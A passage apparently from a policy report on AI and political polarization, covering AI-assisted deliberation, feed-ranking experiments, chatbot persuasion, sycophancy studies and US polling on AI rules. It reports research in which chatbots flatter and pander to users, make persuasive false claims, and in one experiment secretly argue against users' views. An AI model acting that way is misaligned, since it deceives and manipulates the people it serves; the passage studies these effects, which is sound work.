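The second reply concerns how citizens form their views. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they study an issue and discuss it in moderated groups. Enríquez and colleagues, in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite evidence that such discussion makes people better informed and more moderate, and reduces affective polarization. They think this kind of discussion is rare because it is expensive. Organizers need trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and money to pay participants, so even well-funded events reach only a few hundred people. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Public comment periods reach far more people, but participants seldom respond to one another.

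Enríquez and colleagues propose three uses for language models. A model can prompt reflection by asking people to explain their views on a contentious topic before they join the discussion. It can group and summarize thousands of contributions, which would otherwise take a team of staff. Pol.is, an open-source discussion platform, already sorts opinions into clusters in real time. A model can also moderate by checking for incivility and keeping a few people from dominating. Each extra participant then requires computing time instead of staff time, and the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

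The savings may be smaller than this suggests, because paying citizens for their time would cost more than facilitation. Suppose 10,000 people deliberate for eight hours in groups of ten. Hiring a human facilitator for each group at $300 a day would cost $300,000, while paying the participants $15 an hour would cost $1.2 million. AI moderation could eliminate most of the first cost but none of the second. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to get, but not to shortcut the slow work of understanding other people's reasons, since that is what changes minds.

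They set out four principles for such systems:

- Agency: AI should inform people's choices without manipulating them or making the choices for them.
- Respect: it should encourage civility without suppressing real disagreement.
- Equality: everyone should have an equal chance to contribute, whatever their language or education.
- Augmentation: it should support active citizens and never replace them.

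The augmentation principle is the most restrictive. Because of it, Enríquez and colleagues consider AI that generates statements for people to agree on riskier than AI that finds agreement among views people have already expressed. An AI mediator, a language model that drafts statements meant to win agreement from people who disagree, is the riskier kind.

Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence shows parts of AI-assisted deliberation working in carefully designed settings, but not reliably in general use. Models tend to flatter users, and in experiments flattering chatbots made people more extreme and more certain. Participants noticed bias only in chatbots that disagreed with them. Training can tilt a model toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. People who let a model form their opinions may reason less well on their own. Summaries written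 by models also underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the input, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to report what a divided group thinks.

Enríquez and colleagues also note that users may prefer agreement to challenge, so a company that designs for user satisfaction will tend to build a poor facilitator. Governments, universities or charities would probably have to pay for good ones. A public body can run a forum with human moderators and no AI, although the paper presents the choice as one between AI designed for deliberation and AI designed for engagement. The case for AI is therefore strongest when a forum is meant to include many thousands of people, or people who speak different languages.

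### Agreement without power, and the uses of conflict

Even a successful forum may change nothing, because its members don't make the laws. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion in 2017, and the government put the question to a referendum that passed the following year. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004, and 57.7% of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. The rules for using the result mattered as much as the quality of the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues keep language models away from formal decisions, which is a sensible precaution, but it confines their proposal to informal discussion with no guaranteed route to a vote.

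The first reply also weakens the second. If industry money, China and the speed of the technology are holding back AI rules, more agreement among citizens won't remove those obstacles. Majorities of both parties in the Annenberg survey already say that the government has done too little. Such polls can't show legislators which rule voters would accept once they understood its drawbacks. A deliberative forum could, so its best use may be to settle honest disagreement about what good rules are, more than to reduce hostility between the parties.

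Other critics doubt that less conflict is always better. In 1950, a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the parties were too alike to give voters a real choice, and called for clearer differences between them. Its chair, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, later argued that open conflict draws the wider public into disputes that organized interests would otherwise settle in private.

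The 2026 campaign gives this argument some support. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that more than $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had reached state races by August. It also reports that most of the ads researchers cataloged didn't discuss AI, so voters couldn't learn about AI policy from them. Data centers, by contrast, became an open fight between the parties. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. Republicans in Congress responded with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, so the conflict put the problem on the agenda without solving it. The conflict also had a drawback, since data centers are the one AI topic on which Newsweek found the parties far apart.

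Conflict within a party may avoid that drawback. In the New York primary, two Democrats competed over who would be the better advocate of AI safety. In Utah, the White House pressed the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he attacked the AI super PACs instead and won his state Senate race. Voters in both places heard an argument about AI rules without being taught that supporting those rules meant siding with the other party.

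## Whether social media feeds and chatbots make people more polarized

Neither reply settles whether AI systems themselves make people more polarized, which is the first link in the pessimistic argument. Researchers have tested this link more directly than the other three because they can randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots and compare their views afterward. The results are less alarming than the public debate suggests, and they differ by type of polarization.

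### How an engagement-based feed ranks posts

An engagement-based social media feed orders posts by how likely the user is to interact with them. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that the user will click on a post, like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts the user follows.

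In 2023, Twitter, now called X, published the weights it used to rank posts. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a local festival, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The photo's score is (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 1) + (0.005 × 13.5), or about 0.13. For a post insulting the other party, the chances are 5%, 2% and 3%, so it scores 0.45. The insult ranks higher even though the user is half as likely to like it, because a reply, angry or not, counts 27 times as much as a like.

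A platform can offset this. X's formula also subtracted 74 times the probability that the user would react badly, for example by muting the author or asking to see fewer such posts. A 0.5% chance of that would take 0.37 off the insult's score and put the festival post first. Whether ranking by predicted behavior favors hostility therefore depends on the weights and on how often people react this way.

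Twitter's ranking favored hostility to some extent. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users in early 2023 with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 46% of the algorithm's choices expressed animosity toward the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed.

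### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but after three months the two groups did not differ detectably in issue polarization or affective polarization.

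Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular idea that feeds trap people in "echo chambers". In a study of 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the share of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% to 36% for a random subset, without changing how the feed ranked posts. After three months, this had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes chosen in advance, including affective polarization and ideological extremity.

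Critics object that Facebook's ranking wasn't normal at the time, because Meta had made temporary changes around the election to limit unreliable news. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, calculated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter. If the ranked feed was milder than usual, Guess and colleagues' comparison with a chronological feed would understate the effect of the ordinary ranking. This is a fair criticism of their study, but it is weaker against Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups had the ranked feed. It also concerns unreliable news, not hostility toward the other party.

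Outsiders can't settle the dispute by repeating the experiment. Such experiments generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP).

### Experiments on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed what participants saw on X without needing the platform's permission. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and reordered it before it appeared on the screen. A language model scored every political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts with at least four of them. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of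 what participants ordinarily saw.

The experiment followed 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days during the summer 2024 presidential campaign. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, with a separate control group for each. Compared with their control groups, participants who saw 91% fewer flagged posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer, and those who saw 23% more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals at least three years of the national trend.

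This is good evidence that hostile posts cause hostility, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The measured effects also weren't proportional to the number of posts changed, since removing nearly all the flagged posts had a slightly smaller effect than adding about a quarter more. A few unfamiliar hostile posts may do more harm than the ones a user is used to, or the difference may be chance. It is unknown whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

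Platforms may be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. The changes to people's feeds had no detectable effect on time spent, likes or reposts, although Piccardi and colleagues allow that a larger study might find a small one. They also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but posts flagged as hostile drew no more than milder political ones. An engagement-based feed may therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more political posts.

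Piccardi and colleagues compared X's feed with an edited version of it, so they didn't measure the effect of X's own ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested that in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

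Turning the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as inflation and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off had no such effect. Neither change altered affective polarization, and the estimates were very close to zero.

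Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Users who turned it on began to follow conservative activists and went on following them. Their chronological feeds ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If this is how ranking works, the 2020 Facebook experiment came too late to detect it, because its participants had spent years with a ranked feed and still followed the accounts they had picked up. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry could instead arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture.

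The X study may also have detected some issue polarization. Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. If so, the algorithm moved the parties' positions further apart even though their feelings about each other stayed the same. But the evidence is thin, because the relevant comparison included only about 1,200 people, too few to test the parties separately.

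### Why the feed experiments disagree

The experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes the ranking but leaves the political posts, and on Facebook it increased their number. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts and little else, so it isn't surprising that only their experiment affected feelings. The results are compatible if hostile posts do some harm but X's ranking adds too few of them to matter. Gauthier and colleagues found that political posts made up 50% of the algorithmic feed and 47% of the chronological one.

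Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Most people's feelings about the parties have had decades to form and are harder to change than their opinions about a recent news story. This would explain why seven weeks of X's algorithm changed views of Zelensky but not affective polarization.

The shortest experiment found the largest effect on feelings, so duration alone doesn't explain the differences in results. But even three months is short compared with a decade of daily use. No experiment has lasted long enough to show whether small effects build up over the years or whether people get used to hostile posts and stop reacting to them.

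In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants' views on policy became less polarized, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic and colleagues (2021) had people in Bosnia and Herzegovina leave Facebook around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those people came to regard other ethnic groups less favorably, especially if they lived among their own group, perhaps because Facebook was one of the few places where they met anyone else. A platform's effect therefore seems to depend on what people would be doing without it.

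All these experiments share another limitation, which may be the most important one for governing AI. They change the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stay the same, so they can't detect whether ranking changes what politicians write. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported on internal documents about a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them toward negative posts. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reason to blame a platform for their tone. But if they are right, ranking contributes to elite polarization, which also reaches people who don't use Facebook.

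### How far chatbots can move opinions

Unlike a feed, which selects what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7.

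The models' main advantage was the amount of information they could supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and writing speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

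Most of the chatbots' effect wore off. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the initial change remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore has only a small effect months later, and a lasting change would need many conversations.

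In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and also found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so a campaign's influence could depend partly on which company's model it can use.

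But these experiments all require people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen group of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points.

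This is probably because people rarely discuss any given economic policy with a chatbot, so the secret persuader had few chances to influence them. A subject that people ask about more often, such as their health, might produce a larger effect. Even so, this is the most realistic test so far, and it suggests that getting people's attention is now harder than making good arguments. Kunievsky's model, in which easier persuasion draws leaders toward dividing the public, is less worrying if AI has made it easier to argue but not to get people to listen.

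Ordinary chatbot use also seems to have little effect on its own. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model was much more persuasive when instructed to argue for a position, but had no detectable effect when it only provided information.

Persuasion on the scale of these experiments is hard to find in real politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers struggle to detect the effect of any single tactic on an election. Still, it supports the view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that turning AI's persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than studies suggest.

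### When persuasion divides people

Persuasion increases issue polarization only if it pushes groups apart, which depends on who talks to which chatbot. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support safety tests for AI, a gap of 30 points, and chatbots can move support in either group by 10 points. If chatbots argue for the tests with everyone, support rises to 80% and 50%, and the gap is still 30. If Democrats hear only arguments for the tests and Republicans only arguments against them, support becomes 80% and 30%, and the gap grows to 50. If Democrats hear only arguments against the tests and Republicans only arguments for them, support becomes 60% and 50%, and the gap shrinks to 10.

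People seem easier to move away from their own side's view than further toward it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken participants' opinions on housing, immigration and the economy. The conversations left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that any conversation made them more confident. In an election experiment described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chatbot shifted American voters by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. It was especially effective with opposition voters, such as Trump supporters who came to see Kamala Harris more favorably. The second case in the example, in which each side hears only its own arguments, may therefore widen the gap by less than 20 points, because people who already agree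 have little room to move.

This moderating effect could weaken if people come to see chatbots as partisan. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. If that happened more widely, people would discount the chatbots most likely to moderate them, although most of the persuasive effect remained in this experiment.

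Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily make them like their opponents more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how much respect they were willing to show political opponents. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that chatbots reduced issue polarization among 1,035 participants by arguing against their most polarized views.

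Feelings may respond better to surprises about what the other side is like. Lira Luttges and colleagues reduced hostility by having people talk to AI versions of the other party's supporters. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a related method, in which a chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party who disagreed with them, or as an opponent who agreed. But researchers designed these chatbots to bring people together, which is not the purpose of commercial chatbots.

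### Whether chatbots flatter users or moderate them

Commercial chatbots tend to agree with their users, including on politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different politics, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts.

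If people absorb chatbots' flattery, it could polarize them in the way critics say echo chambers do. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues (2025), is the usual evidence for this, and reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. But the effect came from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models in the same research had no effect on political attitudes.

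Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most thorough test of ordinary flattery. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making a final choice. The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions.

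The chatbot flattered people, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the two groups was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among people who used it than among people who had not used a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, the moderating effect shrank, but people still did not end up further apart than those who hadn't used one. The chatbot probably had a moderating effect because even a flattering answer contains facts and counterarguments that the user hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would increase polarization.

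Market pressure might still produce more flattering chatbots, but Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign of it. Among 54 other models, newer ones were not more flattering than older ones. Participants also enjoyed the extra-flattering version less and found it less useful. The study's main weakness is that most of its tasks were not about party politics. People may welcome a counterargument when deciding how to invest but reject one about abortion. The study also measured choices rather than hostility.

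On politics, the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch reached a similar conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He analyzed how the most popular chatbots handle tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best and objected to its labels, such as "center-left" for ChatGPT and "center-right" for Grok. The analysis is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

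The best evidence that chatbots do polarize people comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed millions of comments in the site's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, though comments also became less hostile and toxic. The average ideological change was enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Wang and colleagues attribute this shift to comments written with AI help, which tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced people's views when they replied to their own side and, to a much lesser extent, softened disagreement when they replied to the other.

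These results concern what people post, which may differ from what they believe. Wang and colleagues scored each comment by how closely its wording matched speeches by liberal or conservative members of Congress. AI-assisted writing is longer and more formal, so it might contain more of politicians' stock phrases without expressing more extreme opinions. The researchers also had to infer from a comment's style whether AI had helped write it. Even so, the fall in hostility again shows issue polarization and affective polarization moving in different directions.

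### How much polarization AI systems can be shown to cause

Americans' average rating of the other party, a measure of affective polarization, fell by 27.4 degrees between 1978 and 2024. Removing nearly all the hostile posts from people's X feeds raised their rating of the other party by 2.11 degrees. By a rough calculation, that is about 8% of the fall. Given the confidence interval, the share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

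The 8% figure overstates the damage ranking has already done. It assumes that every American has a feed like those of the participants, whom Piccardi and colleagues selected partly because they saw political posts. It also assumes that the algorithm is responsible for every hostile post, although many would appear in a chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues and Guess and colleagues compared real ranking systems with chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on affective polarization. The direct effect that experiments can demonstrate is therefore between zero and a few percent of the long-run change.

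A comparable calculation isn't possible for issue polarization. X's algorithm may have moved Republicans to the right without moving Democrats, but that finding comes from one platform during one summer, and the direction of the effect probably depends on what the platform's owner chooses to promote.

Chatbots can't explain much of the existing division, since most of it predates ChatGPT. The experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots moderate their users slightly, if they have any effect. The risk is deliberate use, such as a campaign holding repeated conversations with millions of supporters, though the Velez experiment indicates how hard it would be to get people to take part.

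Feeds could account for a larger share of polarization than experiments on individuals can detect, mainly because politicians may have adapted to the kinds of posts that feeds promote. Measuring that effect would require changing the feed for everyone in a region, including politicians and news outlets, and comparing that region with similar ones. No platform is known to have published such an experiment.

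## Whether AI has become a partisan issue for the public

Polls are the main evidence on whether existing partisan disagreements have spread to AI. They measure four things that are easy to confuse: how worried people are about AI, whether they want rules for it, whether they support a particular rule, and whom they trust to administer the rules. One person can be very worried about AI, want it regulated, oppose a ban on data centers, and trust neither party to handle it.

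*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop 2025) draws on two Pew Research Center surveys of American adults, one of 5,023 in June 2025 and one of 3,605 that March. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24–28, 2026. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* covers a Vanderbilt University survey of 1,032 adults in February 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in the spring and ran its survey again in the summer. The Miami Herald reported on a poll about reviewing AI models before release, sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington advocacy group.

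| Subject | Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Worry | AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |
| Rules in general | Favor regulating AI | Axios, February 2026 | 56% | 61% |
| Rules in general | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
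| Named policy | Formal government review before the most advanced models go on wide release | Miami Herald, 2026 | 76% | 64% |
| Named policy | Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |
| Trust | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| Trust | Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% |

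The gap between the parties ranges from 1 to 65 points, depending on the question. Because the wording differs, these results don't form a trend. For example, a 25-point gap on the pace of AI in 2026 doesn't mean the 1-point gap on concern in 2025 has grown.

### Worry and the pace of development

Pew asked how people feel about AI, and the two parties gave nearly the same answers, with about a tenth of each more excited than concerned. AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, which public figures were already arguing over when interviewing began. Several heads of AI companies wanted to slow down, and President Trump did not. A Republican can therefore worry about AI and still think the pace is about right. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who feared that people would overuse AI, become lazy and lose personal connections, but was not bothered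 by the speed.

The AP-NORC poll also found that both parties want much the same things from the government. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted to protect workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both goals, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

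The Annenberg survey shows a similar pattern. In the summer of 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 9 points on personal privacy, 16 on jobs and 21 on the environment, the widest for any of the 13 areas in the two survey rounds. The parties seem to differ most over AI's effects on issues they already disagreed about.

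### Rules in general and named policies

Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favor regulation in the Vanderbilt poll, but much less likely to call for more of it in the Annenberg survey. The 5-point Republican lead in the Vanderbilt poll is probably sampling error, because each party's share of a sample of about 1,000 is only a few hundred people. The difference in question wording is more important. People who answer "too little" are judging what the government has done so far, and in 2026 that meant the Trump administration. A Republican who wants regulation may think Trump has provided enough of it. In the summer round, 31% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said it had done too much.

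Support can also be very high when the question mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people from September 24 to 27, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

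Support that high has to cross party lines. If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 40% of adults, about their share of the Annenberg sample, then most of them must support the standards. Even if all 14% of adults who did not support the standards were Republicans, the remaining 26% would be a 65% majority of the party. This calculation gives a minimum for Republican support but can't show how far apart the parties are.

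Quinnipiac and AP-NORC ran their polls at almost the same time, so comparing them also shows how much wording matters. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 77% chose either to slow down or to stop until companies could show that powerful systems were safe. When AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, about right or too slowly, 64% said too fast. Part of the 13-point difference may come from the mention of safety in one of Quinnipiac's options.

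Which party is more supportive depends on the policy. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to support a formal review before release, but in a University of Maryland survey Republicans were slightly more likely to support banning deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings) from campaign ads (83% to 78%). Majorities in both parties supported both policies. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% wanted states to remain free to regulate AI.

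Majority support for each policy doesn't guarantee majority support for a bill that combines them. Suppose 70% of voters support each of two policies, and voters accept the bill only if they support both. The bill gets 70% support if the same people support both policies, but only 40% if everyone who opposes one policy supports the other.

### Trust in who would run the rules

The parties split most clearly on whom they trust to regulate AI. Just over half of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025, compared with about a third of Democrats. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted. Because this was two months after Trump's inauguration, many people probably took the question about the United States to be about his administration.

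In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped. But Fox News (2026) reports an April poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 84% of self-identified Republicans chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. Overall, voters favored the Democrats by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error.

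In the Fox poll, 97% of respondents named a party, so the question evidently left little room for "neither" or "both". This is the most likely reason its results differ from AP-NORC's. People without a strong view about AI can fall back on party loyalty when they have to choose. The AP-NORC figures are probably a better guide to what voters think now, while the Fox figures suggest what they would do if AI became a contest between the parties.

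Annenberg's comparison of Trump with Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic nominee, falls in between. The gap between the parties on AI was very large, at 65 points, but it was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

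Distrust could break up agreement on a policy, because a law gives power to officials whom some of its supporters may not trust. A Democrat who supports reviewing models before release may not want Trump's appointees to decide which models pass, and a Republican may feel the same way about the next Democratic president's appointees. This may be why standards described as "independent" do so well in polls, although Quinnipiac's question did not say who would write them.

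### How the party gap changed after 2021

Pew has asked Americans several times whether they are more concerned than excited about AI, so its results can be compared over time. In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, the Republican figure had fallen to 50% and the Democratic figure had risen to 51%, closing the gap.

Other surveys suggest that Democrats have since become the more negative party. In the Axios Harris Poll of May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year (Axios, 2026). The two parties' views of AI companies were roughly the same in 2024 but differed considerably by 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). An earlier Fox News poll found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen 7 points overall in two years,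 and 10 points among Democrats.

The change of president is an obvious explanation. Trump made AI development a centerpiece of his economic program, which gave Republicans a party cue to be optimistic and Democrats a cue to be suspicious. The change of president would also explain why Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI while Democrats did not. The Washington Times links the change in opinion to the new administration, but its only evidence is the timing.

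Timing also counts against the explanation. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Joe Biden was president. That is three times the rise between 2023 and 2025. Many people first used a chatbot in the months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so experience with the technology or news about its effects on jobs and schools is a more likely cause of the earlier rise. The new president could explain the fall in Republican concern, but only if concern fell after the 2024 campaign began, and the two Pew surveys are too far apart to show when it fell.

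Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) argues that Trump's executive order to stop states from regulating AI clarified where each side stood. He signed it in December 2025, six months after Pew's last survey, so it can't have closed the partisan gap. It may have helped open a new one in the other direction.

Anthropic angered the Trump administration in early 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in the Axios Harris Poll, which does not fit a simple account of voters following the president. Republicans may not have noticed the dispute, or it may have improved Anthropic's standing among Democrats, who would otherwise have rated it lower than Republicans did.

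If the president's party determines which side is more optimistic, the gap should reverse again under a Democratic president. That would complicate AI governance, because the president's supporters would tend to be satisfied with the existing rules and the opposition would tend to distrust them. If the cause is instead something lasting, such as an association between AI and wealthy Republican donors, Democrats should remain worried even under a Democratic president.

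Worry about AI and support for regulating it have not always gone together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, when Republicans in the general public were more worried than Democrats. Republican officials were nevertheless less supportive of AI regulation in general and of specific measures such as bias audits for hiring software, limits on AI in parole and sentencing decisions, and taxes on companies that use robots. Officials are not typical voters, but the parties evidently had different instincts about regulation before AI became a national campaign issue, which could shape how politicians respond to a given level of public worry.

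### What people expect AI to do to workers

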